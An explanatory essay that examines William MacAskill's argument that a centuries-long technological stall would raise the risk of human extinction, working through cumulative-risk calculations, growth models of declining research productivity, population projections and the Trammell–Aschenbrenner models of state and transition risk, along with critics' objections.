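# Technological stagnation as an existential risk factor: William MacAskill's argument

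## MacAskill's argument that stagnation adds to extinction risk

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. Most of the threats it discusses are sudden, such as pandemics and great-power wars, but the seventh chapter, "Stagnation", covers a long period in which technological progress, and the economic growth that depends on it, falls to about zero. MacAskill argues that stagnation could last for centuries and that, if it came at a bad moment, it would make human extinction considerably more likely.

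The argument requires only a modest form of longtermism. The philosopher Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, sets out the book's case in three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and people alive today can make their lives go better. On this view, extinction is worse than the death of everyone alive because it also rules out everyone who might have lived later. Plant objects that people whose existence depends on present choices may not count in the way that existing people do. His objection applies more strongly to stagnation than to most of the book's other threats, since a stall that begins late this century and lasts five hundred years endangers hardly anyone now living. A reader who gives little weight to future generations can accept every probability in MacAskill's argument and still consider stagnation a minor worry.

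### Existential risk and the time of perils

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, but excludes new dark ages, however terrible, from which humanity eventually recovers. Temporary stagnation is therefore not an existential catastrophe, but it can still be an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises existential risk. Ord had already listed global economic stagnation as one such factor, and MacAskill argues for this in detail in his chapter.

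MacAskill's argument depends on the difference between annual and cumulative risk. Annual risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that one happens during a whole period. A small annual risk can produce a large cumulative risk if the period is long enough.

The annual risk has changed over time. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, described the present as the first time a species has been able to wipe itself out, and also the first time one has been able to travel to the planets and the stars. He thought this coincidence would last a few centuries in a history of 4.5 billion years. In a passage that Ord uses as an epigraph, Sagan imagines the same story on many worlds, where some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through what he calls the time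 of perils, while others perish.

Ord dates the start of humanity's time of perils to the detonation of the first atomic bomb, when human action became a greater danger than nature. He thinks the present level of risk is unsustainable, and that within a few centuries humanity will either reduce it or lose its future. The time of perils is therefore a temporary period in which humanity can destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself.

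MacAskill's account of how humanity reaches safety differs somewhat from Sagan's and Ord's. In Sagan's account, the survivors restrain themselves. Ord blames a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology, and he expects risk to rise with each further century of progress unless people make serious efforts to protect themselves. MacAskill's argument about stagnation requires that some of the protection come from technology that does not exist yet. If restraint and wisdom were enough, humanity could reach safety at any level of technology, and stagnation would be far less dangerous.

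### From a stall to a higher risk of extinction

MacAskill explained his reasoning in August 2022 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he helped found. The argument, as set out in the podcast and the chapter's endnotes, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Technological progress may stall for centuries or longer.
2. It may stall when people already have the means to destroy humanity, such as engineered pathogens, and do not yet have the defences.
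3. Each year of such a stall carries some risk of an existential catastrophe, so cumulative risk grows as the stall goes on.
4. When progress resumes, humanity must still face all the risks from later technologies that it would have faced without the stall.

Therefore a stall at that point raises the total chance of an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill expects a stall mainly because ideas are getting harder to find while shrinking populations will leave fewer people to look for them. Growth has to end eventually. The blogger Scott Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that growth of 2% a year would make the world 10^86 times richer in ten thousand years, and there are not enough atoms for that. In MacAskill's argument, a plateau adds to extinction risk only if it comes before humanity has made itself safe.

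The chapter's historical example is the Islamic Golden Age, when Baghdad and other cities led the world in science. In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill acknowledges that scholars disagree about when the decline came and how steep it was, but he holds that a marked slowdown began between 1200 and 1400. The precedent is only partly helpful, because a leading scientific culture slowed for centuries while progress continued elsewhere, and MacAskill's argument concerns a stall across the entire world at once. According to the same endnotes, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 copies of books in the whole eighteenth century, while European presses printed a billion.

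The risk from stagnation depends on where progress stops. Astral Codex Ten restates the argument for today's technology. Nuclear weapons exist, people can engineer bioweapons, nothing really defends against either, and staying at this level for millennia "is buying a lot of lottery tickets for world destruction". MacAskill's own example in the 80,000 Hours interview is set fifty years ahead, in a world that can make engineered pathogens but needs more advanced technology to stop them. In the same interview, he says that, as he understands the standard growth models, the world gets roughly another century's worth of progress before it levels off. Nobody can know much about the weapons and defences that would exist by then. Another hundred years of research might well produce the missing defences, but it might also produce weapons that no one has yet thought of. The argument requires progress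 to stall after a weapon is developed but before there is protection against it, and MacAskill gives no separate probability for that.

The chapter compares humanity to a free climber partway up a mountain who, as one reader's notes on *What We Owe The Future* paraphrase it, has to push on to the top because stopping would mean falling. The comparison assumes that the mountain has a summit, a point beyond which risk stays low, and economists and philosophers dispute that. It also assumes that there are no ledges where the climber could rest with little danger, and so without needing to hurry. How dangerous a pause would be for humanity depends on the annual risk.

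### How the annual risk accumulates

If the annual extinction risk is a constant p, humanity survives any one year with probability 1 − p and n years in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk over n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill takes an annual risk of 0.1% and says that over centuries it "adds up to a really significant risk overall". The formula gives the following cumulative risks for that figure and for one ten times lower.

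| Annual risk | Over 100 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Humanity's chance of survival halves about every 700 years at the higher rate and about every 7,000 years at the lower one. At the lower rate, a thousand-year stall is no more dangerous than a single century at 0.1%. Whether stagnation is among the largest threats to humanity or a modest one therefore depends heavily on the annual risk, for which MacAskill gives an assumed figure ("let's say").

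Better evidence for that number is hard to find. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is probably the closest the world has come to a full nuclear war, and even with documents that came to light later, Ord puts the chance that it would have escalated to one between 10% and 50%. He also warns against equating such a war with the end of humanity. An estimate of the annual risk has to combine guesses at how often such crises arise, how often they escalate, and how often the result would be irrecoverable. The product could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

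In the formula, the annual risk also stays constant for as long as the stagnation lasts. One reason to doubt this comes from MacAskill himself, who told 80,000 Hours that his estimates of existential risk are lower than Ord's partly because he thinks society corrects itself. People do not want to die in a catastrophe, he argues, so the arguments for precautions tend to win over the coming decades. (He makes an exception for war, when "all bets are off".) A stagnant society would have centuries to correct itself with tools it already had, for example by stockpiling protective equipment, watching more closely for new diseases and negotiating treaties. If the annual risk began at 0.1% and halved every century, the cumulative risk would never exceed about 18%, however long the stagnation lasted. The risk could instead rise over time, as the knowledge needed to make a pathogen spread to more people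 and the equipment became cheaper. MacAskill's calculation doesn't show which would happen, so a constant rate is best treated as a simple middle case.

### Why the later risks remain

In endnote 7.63 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes the risk incurred during stagnation as "purely additive". Stagnation would postpone the dangers of technologies still to come, but humanity would still have to manage all of them afterward, in addition to the dangers it had faced during the centuries of stagnation.

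Strictly speaking, the probabilities of survival multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that later technologies carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe regardless of when humanity develops them, and that a century of stagnation with a risk of 0.1% a year comes first. Humanity has a 0.905 probability of surviving the stagnation and a 0.8 probability of surviving the later technologies, so its probability of surviving both is 0.72. The total risk is about 28%, compared with 20% without the stagnation.

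This reasoning assumes that waiting does not reduce the later risks, so the 20% is still 20% after the delay. MacAskill states this in the endnote without arguing for it, and someone could reasonably disagree. Ord thinks the basic problem is that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, which takes time to gain. A stall would keep that power roughly constant and give wisdom time to grow.

With the same illustrative figures, a century of delay at an annual risk of 0.1% would lower the overall risk only if it cut the later risk from 20% to below about 12%. That is a large reduction, though perhaps not an absurd one. Five hundred years of delay at that rate could never lower the overall risk, because the 39% risk of waiting is larger than the whole of the later risk. If the annual risk is only 0.01%, five hundred years of delay would only need to cut the later risk to just under 16%. MacAskill's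 case is therefore strong for long stalls at a high annual risk, but for short stalls or low risk it depends mostly on the assumption in the endnote.

### The values of the people who restart growth

MacAskill's second reason for concern is that the values guiding the world when growth resumes could be quite unlike today's, because a stall of several centuries gives societies time to change a great deal. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who regards liberal democracy as fragile might well expect those values to be worse. Dictatorship could become the normal form of government during the stall.

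The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* that growth makes people more willing to cooperate and that they behave worse when it stops. MacAskill finds this plausible but isn't very confident of it. Friedman was concerned with years or decades within a democracy, whereas MacAskill has in mind hundreds of years, over which values could drift for many reasons besides a poor economy. The chapter does suggest one way stagnation itself might make values worse. The reviewer Hillary Sillitto (2022), in *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today*, quotes its suggestion that a stagnant world would offer much weaker economic reasons for critical thinking and scientific inquiry, and would select for other values, "such as those favouring hierarchy and conformity".

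MacAskill is agnostic about whether the values of a later world would be better or worse than today's. They might be better, since moral progress could continue while technology stood still, and he told 80,000 Hours that he raises the matter because it is important either way and deserves more research. But his agnosticism is hard to reconcile with the "purely additive" endnote. The people who restart growth will also handle the next dangerous technologies. If they are wiser and more cooperative than the present generation, the later risks shrink, and if they are more authoritarian or more warlike, those risks may grow. Since MacAskill does not know how values will change, he cannot be sure that the later risks will stay the same. He can assume at most that the possible gains and losses roughly cancel out.

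### How likely a stall is, and how it would end

In a note in the book, MacAskill puts the probability that the world will tend towards stagnation this century at one in three. In the August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he thought this "a little high now, but not wildly high". As a rough illustration, a one-in-three chance of a 500-year stall at an annual risk of 0.1% would add about 13 percentage points to existential risk, before allowing for catastrophes that later technologies would have caused anyway. At an annual risk of 0.01%, the same stall would add less than two points. Both figures favour the argument, because they assume that every stall lasts five centuries and falls between the development of weapons and of defences against them.

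MacAskill expects stagnation to end eventually. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might allow one set of values to persist indefinitely. In an endnote to the chapter on stagnation, he adds that a stagnant world would not have such AI, because a world that had it would not be stagnating. He therefore expects cultures to keep changing over thousands of years until one emerges that restarts growth.

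The most likely candidates are cultures that keep having many children while the rest of the world's population shrinks. If such a group keeps its members, its share of humanity grows, and eventually the total population and the number of possible researchers rise again. The endnotes discuss the sociologist Rodney Stark's 1984 prediction that the Mormons would soon have a worldwide following comparable to that of Islam or Buddhism, but add that most of the growth he observed came from conversion. Growth through births may last longer, because groups that win converts quickly often lose them quickly too.

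Recovery by this route would be slow, since a group of one million people growing at 1% a year needs about 900 years to reach eight billion. *What We Owe the Future* notes that governments would have no economic motive to speed it up, because a larger population would make a country richer only after hundreds of years, so the growth would have to come from religious or other cultural motives. Having many different cultures would help, because each has its own chance of being the exception. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out a tension in the book, which describes the present as a time of competing worldviews but also refers to a "single global culture". If the second description is more accurate, there are fewer candidates and the wait may be longer. At MacAskill's 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over 900 years would be about 59%.

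## Whether a shrinking population would halt technological progress

MacAskill expects a stall mainly because of what economists call semi-endogenous growth models. In these models, growth comes from new ideas that people produce, but ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. The long-run pace of growth therefore depends on how fast the population grows, which the simplest versions take as given.

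### The growth model

In its simplest form the model is one equation:

g = c × R / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers), A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The difficulty term, A^β, rises as technology advances, and β sets how steeply. If β is 2, an economy needs four times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate each time technology doubles. If β is 0, difficulty never rises and a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady growth forever, as many older models assume.

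The endnotes to *What We Owe The Future* quote a warning from the economist Daron Acemoglu that "technology" in growth models also covers how well an economy organises its markets. A, the variable for technology in these models, is therefore a poor guide to any particular invention, such as a defence against engineered pathogens.

### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady growth. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For the US economy as a whole, it uses the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the going wage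 for skilled workers.

Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore dropped 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the economy has to double that effort every 13 years to keep growing as fast as before.

An economy-wide average could mislead if new industries kept appearing, so the team also examined particular fields. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. But cancer research had been getting more productive until the mid-1980s, and research on cotton yields became more productive by one of two measures. Excluding that cotton measure, the estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips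 to 7.2 for one measure of corn, so a stagnant world might find some defences much more easily than the average suggests.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual reading of these trends. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research. The part of firms' growth that patenting does not account for has declined. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding researchers may not restore rapid growth if the constraint lies outside research. By the same reasoning, losing researchers might do less harm than the model implies. The finding is also mildly reassuring about safety, which depends much more on someone inventing the defences than on rising incomes. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and firms may just be patenting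 smaller advances.

### Why MacAskill assumes a fourfold increase

The 2017 working paper put β at 3.4 for the whole US economy. The version published in 2020 puts it at roughly 3, which means each doubling of technology takes eight times the research effort, rather than the four times MacAskill uses.

MacAskill explains in the endnotes that total factor productivity misses some of what technology does for living standards, because better technology also leads people to accumulate more capital. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner redid the calculation for him using US income per person, which grew 3.7-fold between 1950 and 2014 while research effort grew about 12-fold. Those are annual growth rates of roughly 2% and 4%, so β is about 2. MacAskill acknowledges that this may be too low, since incomes also rose for one-off reasons unrelated to technology. But the effort figures focus on formal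 research and may exaggerate the growth in total effort. The fourfold figure is the cautious choice for his argument because it implies a smaller slowdown in progress.

### A worked example

Suppose technology grows by 2% a year today and β is 2. If research effort stays constant, technology after t years is √(1 + 0.04t) times today's level, or about 2.2 times after a century. By then the difficulty term is five times as large, so growth has fallen to 0.4% a year, a fifth of its starting rate. Technology doubles in the first 75 years and takes another 300 to double again. At a steady 2%, it would have grown more than sevenfold in the first century.

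If research effort instead shrinks by 1% a year, technology after t years is √(1 + 4(1 − e^(−0.01t))) times today's level. The exponential term approaches zero, so technology approaches but never exceeds √5 (about 2.2) times today's level. A workforce held at today's size would reach that level in a century, because it would do as much research in that time as the shrinking workforce does over the whole of the future.

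| Research effort | Effort needed per doubling | After 100 years | After 500 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Fourfold | 2.2 | 4.6 | None |
| Shrinking 1% a year | Fourfold | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Constant | Eightfold | 1.9 | 3.1 | None |
| Shrinking 1% a year | Eightfold | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

It is too pessimistic to assume that research effort starts declining today. If effort first grew by 4% a year for another 40 years, technology would keep growing at 2% a year during that time, then slow towards a ceiling of about five times today's level. That is about 80 years of progress at the current rate, close to the extra century that MacAskill mentioned to 80,000 Hours.

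### Jones's "Empty Planet"

Charles Jones of Stanford University, who also worked on the study of research productivity, models the general case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He shows that when the population keeps shrinking, living standards level off while the number of people falls towards zero, which he calls the Empty Planet result. If productivity growth starts at 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, income per person ends up 60–90% higher than today. In the older models, where ideas do not get harder to find, it ends up 170% higher, so income still levels off even if Bloom and colleagues are wrong that ideas are getting harder to find.

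Unlike a shrinking population, a constant population of any size has living standards that rise without limit in Jones's model, because it keeps having ideas, though the rise gets slower and slower. Over a few centuries, this difference may matter little to MacAskill's argument. In the worked example, growth falls to 0.1% a year after 500 years even with constant effort, which is stagnation in practice.

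Jones argues that a shrinking population would not grow rich from the machines and buildings it inherits, because capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% or less. The inherited capital per person would therefore fall.

Jones also lets parents in his model choose how many children to have. Parents do not take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone, so they have fewer than would be best for society, and a government could correct this with subsidies. But if it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, the best policy in the model no longer restores growth. By then, knowledge is so plentiful relative to people that an extra person's ideas add too little to justify raising more children. This result depends on the numbers Jones chose. He also judges policies by their effects on consumption and population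 but not on extinction risk, and including that risk might justify subsidizing more children even then.

Jones warns that his results "are not a forecast". Medicine might end death from old age, groups with high fertility might come to make up most of the population, or AI might take over the search for ideas. He also notes that the outcome could be worse, since living standards would fall if people gradually lost knowledge. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a later model in which population growth still drives long-run growth, but the model allows a case where technological progress makes up for demographic decline.

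### How fast the population might fall

Technological progress would hit a ceiling if the population shrank, but would only slow if it levelled off. In the book, MacAskill relies on a 2020 projection in *The Lancet* by Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues at the University of Washington. They expect the population to peak at about 9.7 billion in the 2060s and fall below nine billion by 2100, provided that women's education and access to contraception keep improving. The UN projected in 2019 that growth would slow but continue to the end of the century. MacAskill sides with Vollset because he thinks the UN underestimated how far fertility will fall. In the 80,000 Hours interview, however, he spoke of a plateau at about 11 billion, which matches the milder case in the worked example.

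The UN's projections have since moved closer to Vollset's. Its 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and declining slightly by 2100. They put world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, a little above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. South Korea's rate that year was about 0.75, at which each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before. Populations start to shrink some time after birth rates fall, because large generations born earlier are still having children.

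The world's population would shrink by 1% a year over the long run if women averaged about 1.5 births. Jones gives an average of 1.7 for high-income countries, with 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. The worked example therefore requires fertility worldwide to settle between the rich countries' average and their lowest rates, and to stay there for centuries.

### Whether policy can raise births

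Hungary has tried harder than most countries to raise its birth rate. Its government offers couples loans that it writes off when they have a third child, and since 2020 it has exempted mothers of four or more from income tax for life. Fertility rose from about 1.25 births per woman in 2010 to about 1.6 in 2021, but by 2024 it was back below 1.4. Even the rise is hard to credit to the policy. The Czech Republic's rate rose to about 1.8 and then fell just as sharply, without a campaign on that scale. The annual rate can also rise because women have children earlier, even if they don't have more over their lives.

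Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, want the population to stabilise but reject coercion. For their book *After the Spike* (2025), they looked at countries with good records where women's average lifetime births had fallen below 1.9, and found none that had returned to replacement level. This evidence makes a quick recovery unlikely, but it covers only a few generations, so it cannot rule out the slow recovery through high-fertility cultures that MacAskill expects.

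Slowing the population decline would still help, even without stopping it. In the worked example, slowing it from 1% a year to 0.5% raises the ceiling on technology from 2.2 times today's level to 3 times, though only a return to replacement fertility would remove the ceiling.

### Untapped talent and the limits of the model

Schliesser accuses MacAskill of presenting a model as a reliable guide to the distant future, and cites Jones's own warning in support. He adds that small errors in a growth model matter more the further ahead one looks. He is right about the numbers. If β is 0 instead of 3, the ceiling in the worked example rises from 1.9 to 7.4 times today's technology, and defences that are out of reach under the lower ceiling might be routine under the higher one. But technology reaches a ceiling in both cases, and MacAskill's probability of one in three for stagnation leaves considerable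 room for the model to be wrong. Schliesser also describes Jones's work as a dressed-up version of the Solow–Swan model of the 1950s. That model takes technological progress as given, whereas Jones explains it by the number of people, and MacAskill's argument depends on that explanation.

Another objection is that people also get better at finding ideas. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* argues that over the long run this has more than made up for the growing difficulty, because growth has sped up over history. But that acceleration took place while the population was rising, as the semi-endogenous model would predict, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the population shrank. There is little evidence on shrinking or isolated populations. The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, noted that Tasmania's technology declined over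 thousands of years and that the small population of neighbouring Flinders Island died out. Kremer doubted that such cases matter much for the world as a whole.

MacAskill illustrates his worry by imagining a world whose only new technologies come from Switzerland. Schliesser's better point is that neither MacAskill nor Jones properly considers what would happen if much of the world had Switzerland's level of education. Many potential researchers now never get the chance to do research. MacAskill's answer is that drawing on this untapped talent would help, but can be done only once. He told 80,000 Hours that the share of people in research cannot exceed 100% and that the practical limit is much lower. Schliesser concedes that the gain may be a one-off.

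The one-off gain could still be large. If the world had five times as many researchers, the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 2.2 to about 4.6 times today's technology, even if their numbers then shrank by 1% a year. Research effort would take about 160 years to fall back to its present level. MacAskill's argument concerns whether the defences arrive before progress stops, so a one-off gain might be enough.

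### Whether fewer people make history more dangerous or only slower

MacAskill measures danger per year, but the economist Kevin Kuruc, also at the University of Texas at Austin, suggests measuring it per person. In *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (2023), Kuruc starts from the same growth model and observes that technology depends on the total number of person-years lived so far. If a breakthrough takes 100,000 person-years, a population of 100 reaches it in 1,000 years and a population of 500 in 200 years, but the same people, in order of birth, live before and after it. The larger population goes through the same history faster, but no individual in it is better off.

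The effect of population size then depends on how history ends. If an asteroid kills everyone in year 500, the larger population will have lived 250,000 years of life and the smaller one only 50,000. But if the danger comes from people, and one person in 100,000 is evil enough to make a bioweapon that kills everyone, the expected number of people who live before the catastrophe is the same in both populations. The smaller one takes longer to reach that number.

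A serious problem with MacAskill's argument is that it holds the annual risk fixed however many people are alive. At 0.1% a year, a 500-year stall carries a cumulative risk of 39%. If the annual risk instead starts at 0.1% and falls in proportion to a population shrinking by 1% a year, the cumulative risk never rises above about 9.5%, however long the stall lasts.

Kuruc's assumption fits lone attackers best but fits war poorly, because a world of two billion people could have as many hostile governments and nuclear warheads as a world of eight billion. Technology that reduces risk does not change his result, provided that risk stays proportional to population. A larger population develops the safer technology sooner but has more potential attackers in the meantime, so the chance that any given future person will exist stays the same. Kuruc notes that this result conflicts with a 2020 model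 by Aschenbrenner. He also notes that larger or more advanced societies might be better able to survive an asteroid, and says he remains confused about which risks belong in which category.

Prolonged population decline is also dangerous in itself. Eight billion people shrinking by 1% a year would number only about 50 million after 500 years, and none would be left after about 2,300. Kuruc calls this outcome "voluntary extinction", and reports that Geruso and Spears worry about humanity becoming so small that it is vulnerable. A population of 50 million would include far fewer people capable of building a weapon, but a plague or war that today's population would survive might wipe it out.

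## Whether faster growth leads out of the dangerous period

A stall adds to existential risk only if further progress would have made humanity safer, which depends on the kind of danger. State risk accrues for as long as humanity stays in a given condition, such as having nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from moving to a new technology, however long the move takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), applies it to AI. Gan points out that slowing down adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. During a complete pause, transition risk stops but state risk continues.

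### An example with ten levels of technology

Suppose humanity must pass through ten levels of technology before it is safe. It faces a state risk of 0.1% a year, the figure MacAskill uses, and a transition risk of 1% with each move to a new level. If this takes 100 years, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving the state risk and a 90.4% chance (0.99^10) of surviving the ten moves, so the cumulative risk is about 18%. If it takes 1,000 years, the chance of surviving the ten moves stays the same, but the chance of surviving the state risk falls to 37% and the cumulative risk rises to about 67%.

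Speed may also make each move more dangerous, because people have less time to test a technology and prepare for it. If the faster crossing raises transition risk to 10% per level, its cumulative risk is about 68%, and it loses its advantage over the slower one.

| Length of crossing | Annual state risk | Transition risk per level | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
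| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1% | 67% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | 68% |
| 100 years | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 18% |

If state risk is 0.1% a year, crossing the dangerous period faster is safer as long as transition risk is below about 9.5% per level. If state risk is 0.01% a year, that threshold falls to about 1.9%. People who think the present is fairly safe therefore have much less reason to hurry.

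If humanity stalled for 500 years before the 100-year crossing, the cumulative risk would rise from 18% to about 50%, because the stall would add state risk and humanity would still have to make the same ten moves. If humanity stopped for good, it would avoid those moves, and its cumulative risk would stay below the fast crossing's 18% for the first 200 years. After that, the state risk alone would exceed 18% and keep rising.

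### The economic case for growth

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) made the first detailed economic case that growth leads to safety. Critics usually discuss the revised version, Aschenbrenner (2020). He later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. Their paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), gives two reasons why faster progress would lower existential risk.

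The first is that humanity would spend less time at each risky level of technology. If X is the sum of the annual risk over all future years, the probability that humanity never destroys itself is e^(−X). X can also be calculated by multiplying the annual risk at each level of technology by the years spent there and adding up the results. If progress always went twice as fast, humanity would spend half as long at each level and X would halve. But if the annual risk never falls towards zero, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast progress goes.

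A permanent stall also makes X infinite, because the annual risk stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may have been much lower then, but the world would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If this setback were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

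Unlike the first mechanism, the second gives a reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Environmental economists use the term Kuznets curve for a pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to clean up. In an existential risk Kuznets curve, risk first rises with technology and then falls as richer societies spend more on safety.

In the 2024 model, the annual risk is

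d × A^a × x^b

Here A is the level of technology, d is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous product or paying for pandemic monitoring. The exponent a sets how fast technology adds danger, and b sets how strongly these sacrifices reduce it. In the paper's simulation, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the annual risk doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption and put all the gains into safety, x halves and so does the annual risk.

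How much people choose to give up depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the simulation's γ of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about two-thirds less to someone whose consumption has doubled. Richer people gain less from further consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend more on safety. They do this without special concern for distant generations, since the model discounts the future at 2% a year. But this can prevent a catastrophe only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the annual risk falls too slowly, even under the best policy, and a catastrophe is certain.

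Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts with an annual risk of about 0.1% today, which rises for another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving is about 65%. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so this is not a forecast. In the simulation, the annual risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

The simulation supports MacAskill's fear of a long stall much more strongly than it supports speeding up technological progress. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, while a 500-year stall with a 0.1% annual risk would cut that chance from 65% to about 39%.

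Slow progress would eventually be fatal too. With the simulation's numbers, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time, so that each doubling of the time elapsed multiplies technology more than 32-fold. In the earlier worked example, a constant number of researchers multiplies it by only about 1.4 with each doubling. A stable population would therefore not be enough, because people would keep getting richer but too slowly for safety spending to keep X finite.

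Neither version of the model helps determine whether a stall is likely, because Aschenbrenner assumed a population that grows forever and the 2024 model takes steady technological growth as given. In his original model, humanity cannot avoid an eventual catastrophe if consumption adds to risk much faster than safety spending reduces it and research yields sharply diminishing returns.

### When speed makes things worse

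The result can reverse if most of the danger is transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the annual risk from new technologies depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies this annual risk by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level, so the risk per level is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk and speed makes no difference. When ζ is above 1, going faster is more dangerous. In the ten-level example, a tenfold increase in speed raised the risk per level about tenfold, which corresponds to a ζ of about 2.

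Good policy can raise the threshold. Once a society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration increases transition risk in the model only if ζ exceeds 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. This is partly because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether ten laboratories are doing risky work or a hundred, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared precautions, so the threshold of 5 deserves little weight.

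If all the danger were transition risk, stopping growth would be safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest existential risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from this version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that the safest rate may be finite when faster growth adds to transition risk, but is above zero if there is any state risk. This result applies over an unlimited future; in the ten-level example, stopping was safer for the first two centuries.

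Faster growth is also dangerous when safety improves at its own pace, however fast technology grows. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the annual risk is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than the time elapsed, but a catastrophe is certain if it grows faster. Treaties and trust between governments may well develop this way, since better technology does little to speed them up.

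### Thorstad's doubts about a safe future

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis is probably false. People who think risk is high usually point to the destructive power of recent technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

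Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall too weak. Greater unity among nations would help, but a country with 5% of the world's people already bears 5% of the loss from a catastrophe, so acting for all of humanity would increase its stake at most twentyfold. He thinks risk would have to fall by a far larger factor than that. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks.

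Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he has several objections to Aschenbrenner's version. One is that risk in the original model comes from consumption. That makes sense for climate change, but the dangers that worry most pessimists, such as engineered pathogens, come from technology. People could consume much less without making a pathogen any harder to build. The 2024 model largely answers this objection. In it, technology raises the annual risk directly, but the risk can still fall because people can spend part of their extra wealth on controlling the dangers technology creates.

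Thorstad also points out that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. The 2024 model does not resolve this problem, because it assumes that b is larger than a, so that people can always reduce risk by putting the gains from new technology into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption on the ground that otherwise humanity could survive only by letting consumption fall to zero, but this is not evidence that the assumption is true.

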